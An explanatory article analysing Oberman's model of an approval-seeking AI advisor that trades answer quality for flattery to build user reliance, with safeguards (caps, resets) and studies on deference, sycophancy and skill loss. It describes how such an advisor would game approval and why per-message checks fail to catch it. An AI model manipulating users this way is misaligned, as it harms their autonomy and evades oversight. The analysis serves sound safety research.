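Suppose the advisor's reward in each round is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that approval depends on the quality of the message, plus an extra amount αε, because people who already defer to an advisor question its answers less and rate them higher.

The advisor can send its best answer, which builds no reliance, or a more flattering and slightly less useful message that does. The second kind loses c in approval now but raises approval in every later round. How much that is worth depends on the *discount factor*, γ, which is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. If reliance doesn't fade, the later gains add up to

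αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ).

In Oberman's example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. The first reliance-building message lowers the advisor's reward by 0.1, then raises it by 0.01 in every later round. This is a net gain if 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) is more than 0.1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.909. With a lower γ, the advisor always gives its best answer.

At γ = 0.95, all later rounds together are worth 19 times as much as the present one, so the first such message earns 0.19 for a cost of 0.1. As reliance grows there is less left to gain, and the messages stop paying when

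ε = 1 − 0.1/0.19 ≈ 47 percent.

The advisor reaches that level after 64 messages and gives its best answers from then on. At γ = 0.99, it would continue to about 90 percent.

In the example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task she values and an easy alternative. Without advice, she would always do the hard task. Both kinds of message direct her to the easy one, so at a reliance of 47 percent she does what she values in 53 percent of rounds. Without fading, her reliance stays at that level, so she does no better when the advisor goes back to giving its best answers.

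This advisor picks messages for their predicted effect on her reliance, and its objective doesn't depend on which task she does. Keeping its forecasts of her choices out of message selection would therefore not remove the incentive to increase her reliance.

### Why checking single messages fails

A developer might check that no message can change a person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Oberman shows that every message passes this check, because in the model a message affects behaviour only through the share that already follows the advice. If reliance is zero at launch, the advisor looks harmless then and keeps passing the check as reliance climbs to 47 percent.

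A fixed limit on how much any message may change behaviour has the same weakness. A flattering message could tell Ana to do what she was already about to do, which would not change her behaviour that day but could make her more likely to follow the next message.

The result doesn't rule out every check on single messages, because in the model a filter that recognised and blocked reliance-building messages would solve the problem. In practice such messages may be hard to recognise, since each may add very little to reliance. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

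### Caps on reliance

A *cap* is a limit on ε that the conversation can't raise. In Oberman's example, a cap of 20 percent means the person does the task she values in at least 80 percent of rounds, whatever the advisor sends. The advisor still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap.

The guarantee is weaker outside this example. For a cap of ε̄, Oberman proves that the person loses at most ε̄/(1 − γ)² of the value she could have secured on her own. She can never lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.95 the bound adds nothing unless the cap is below 5 percent.

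It is also unclear how a developer would enforce a cap, because measuring Ana's reliance would require knowing what she would have done without the advice. The developer could limit how often she asks, or send her to a nurse for some decisions, but these would limit ε only indirectly.

### Memory resets

The other safeguard resets reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds. If the session is short enough, the advisor has no incentive to build reliance because it can't make up the initial loss before the reset. At γ = 0.95, a reliance-building message at the start of a 15-round session loses the advisor 0.1 and gains it 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, so building reliance never produces a net gain in a session of that length. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, which exceeds the loss.

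The change in behaviour at that point is small. In a 16-round session, the best policy includes only one reliance-building message, which raises reliance to 1 percent. In a 30-round session, it would include 12 and raise reliance to about 11 percent. A reset also protects people less if they start each session already trusting the advisor, or come to trust it greatly within one session.

The reset Oberman describes wipes the advisor's memory, but this need not change the person's habits. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions, but these people still reported taking more of its advice as the days went on, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. Resetting Ana's reliance might require a break from the advisor as well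 as a memory wipe.

Both safeguards also have drawbacks. A cap limits good advice along with bad, and an advisor that doesn't keep Ana's history may have no record of which drugs she takes.

Neither safeguard undoes what has already happened. Suppose a cap holds reliance at 10 percent, but the advisor recommends the same irreversible step in every round. The chance that the person has taken it by the end of round 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Resetting her reliance would not reverse the step, just as it would not reverse Ana's operation.

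### What the model leaves out

In the model, people either follow the message or ignore it. Real people also use advice as evidence for their own plans. A driver who hears "turn left" may infer traffic ahead and take a third route. Ana does something similar when she reads survival figures and decides on surgery, so the model does not describe how wording influences her. Oberman sets this use of advice aside.

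The quality of the advice doesn't affect reliance either. Someone who receives terrible advice for a year trusts the advisor as much as someone who receives excellent advice, if the messages build reliance equally. This is a reasonable worst-case assumption, but people sometimes stop using an app that gets them lost, and they often have good reason to rely on one that doesn't.

In the model, a person loses nothing in practice if the advisor always recommends what she would have chosen. But Oberman still counts her as having less power, because she could not fully resist if the advisor changed its behaviour. Critics of government nudging make a similar complaint about uncontrolled power.

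Oberman also holds the person's values fixed and leaves changes in what people want to future work. The model therefore does not represent an advisor that gradually persuades Ana to care less about her independence.

The model also leaves out loss of skill, since it assumes that people would always do as well on their own as they did at the start. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found otherwise for arithmetic. In their better-controlled experiment, 585 people worked through a set of fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5 and some without, and then everyone attempted three more without help. Those who had been given GPT-5 earlier solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints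 solved 76 percent, but they chose how to use it, so the way they used it may not explain the difference.

Fifteen minutes of fractions is very different from a year of personal decisions. But if people lose judgement in the same way, a reset could leave Ana to make her own decisions after she has become worse at making them. An advisor could also plan to prevent this. In a simulation from *When not to help* (2025), the best long-term policy withholds advice on familiar tasks to keep people engaged. Patience is therefore dangerous in Oberman's model because the advisor's reward for waiting is approval.

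### Deference in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for deference in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

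The researchers asked whether a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. They mostly measured the potential for these harms rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards. Their scale for actions is closest to reliance in Oberman's model, since it covers people who hand over decisions to the AI or have it write personal messages for them.

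Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 6,000 had severe potential for distorted action, compared with 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs. About 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence, such as a user saying they couldn't get through the day without the AI. Milder cases were much more common. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms.

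These results support the assumption that some people follow the advice they are given. Users asked "what should I do?", received complete scripts for messages to partners or relatives, and appeared to send them unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 percent of conversations that a user had acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

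In the model, the advisor actively builds reliance, but in these conversations the users usually asked to be told what to do. Deferring is not always a mistake, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat it as one.

The study provides much weaker evidence that reliance grows. It examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person over time. Within conversations, people who handed over decisions more often did so at a steady level than at an increasing one. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But this increase may have occurred because different people were giving ratings or because users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

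### Whether reliance grows and earns approval

Studies that follow the same people over time are better suited to this question. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their own dependence on AI over more than a year, and their average rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. This fits the model, but the increase is modest and could partly reflect AI becoming more useful.

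Experimental evidence also suggests that some messages build more reliance than others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Compared with a neutral AI, a flattering one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to consult AI and to consult friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and persisted, whereas in the model steady flattery would keep increasing reliance.

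The assumption that reliance itself raises approval has mixed support. In the five-day trial, people found the chatbot more useful and competent as they took more of its advice. But in the year-long study, positive attitudes to AI fell while dependence rose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) likewise found that the appeal of emotional conversations with AI declined while reliance grew. If people can rely on an advisor more while liking it less, α may be small or even negative, and an advisor that seeks approval would have little reason to build reliance.

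The value of c is also uncertain. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm. They gave it less often than average when they seemed to have acted on the advice, or adopted its value judgements, against their own values. The first result suggests that encouraging deference may not reduce approval at the time. If c were zero and reliance did raise approval, the threshold of 0.909 would disappear, and building reliance would raise total approval even in a two-round session. Resetting after 15 rounds would then not remove the incentive to build reliance.

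Ratings matter only if they shape the advisor. They can do so through a *preference model*, which developers often train to predict which replies people prefer and then use to score replies when training the AI. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, such as a direct verdict on a moral question that the user should decide. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

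### How models respond to requests for a decision

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether models' replies support people's capacity to shape their own future. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and OpenAI's o3 scored the replies of 25 models. The averages, out of 100, were as follows:

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
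|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value the user holds | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's partner | 33.0 |

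The fourth behaviour is the most relevant to reliance. The imaginary users asked the model to make an important decision and said they would act on its answer. The models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8.

Sturgeon and colleagues made these tests deliberately hard by adding arguments for handing the decision to the model, such as the user's stress, because the models had consistently left it to the user in early trials. People may also disagree about what a good reply is. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, o3's scores matched their average moderately well, but individual people's scores matched one another much less.

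The benchmark supports the model's assumption that an advisor can choose between replies that invite reliance and replies that don't. Developers seem able to change which kind their models give. Three Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, have since had several successors, so the scores don't describe current systems.

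No real users acted on these replies, and each test ended after one reply, so the scores can't supply a value for η. A model that recommends quitting a job may make one user more dependent and lead another to stop asking it for advice.
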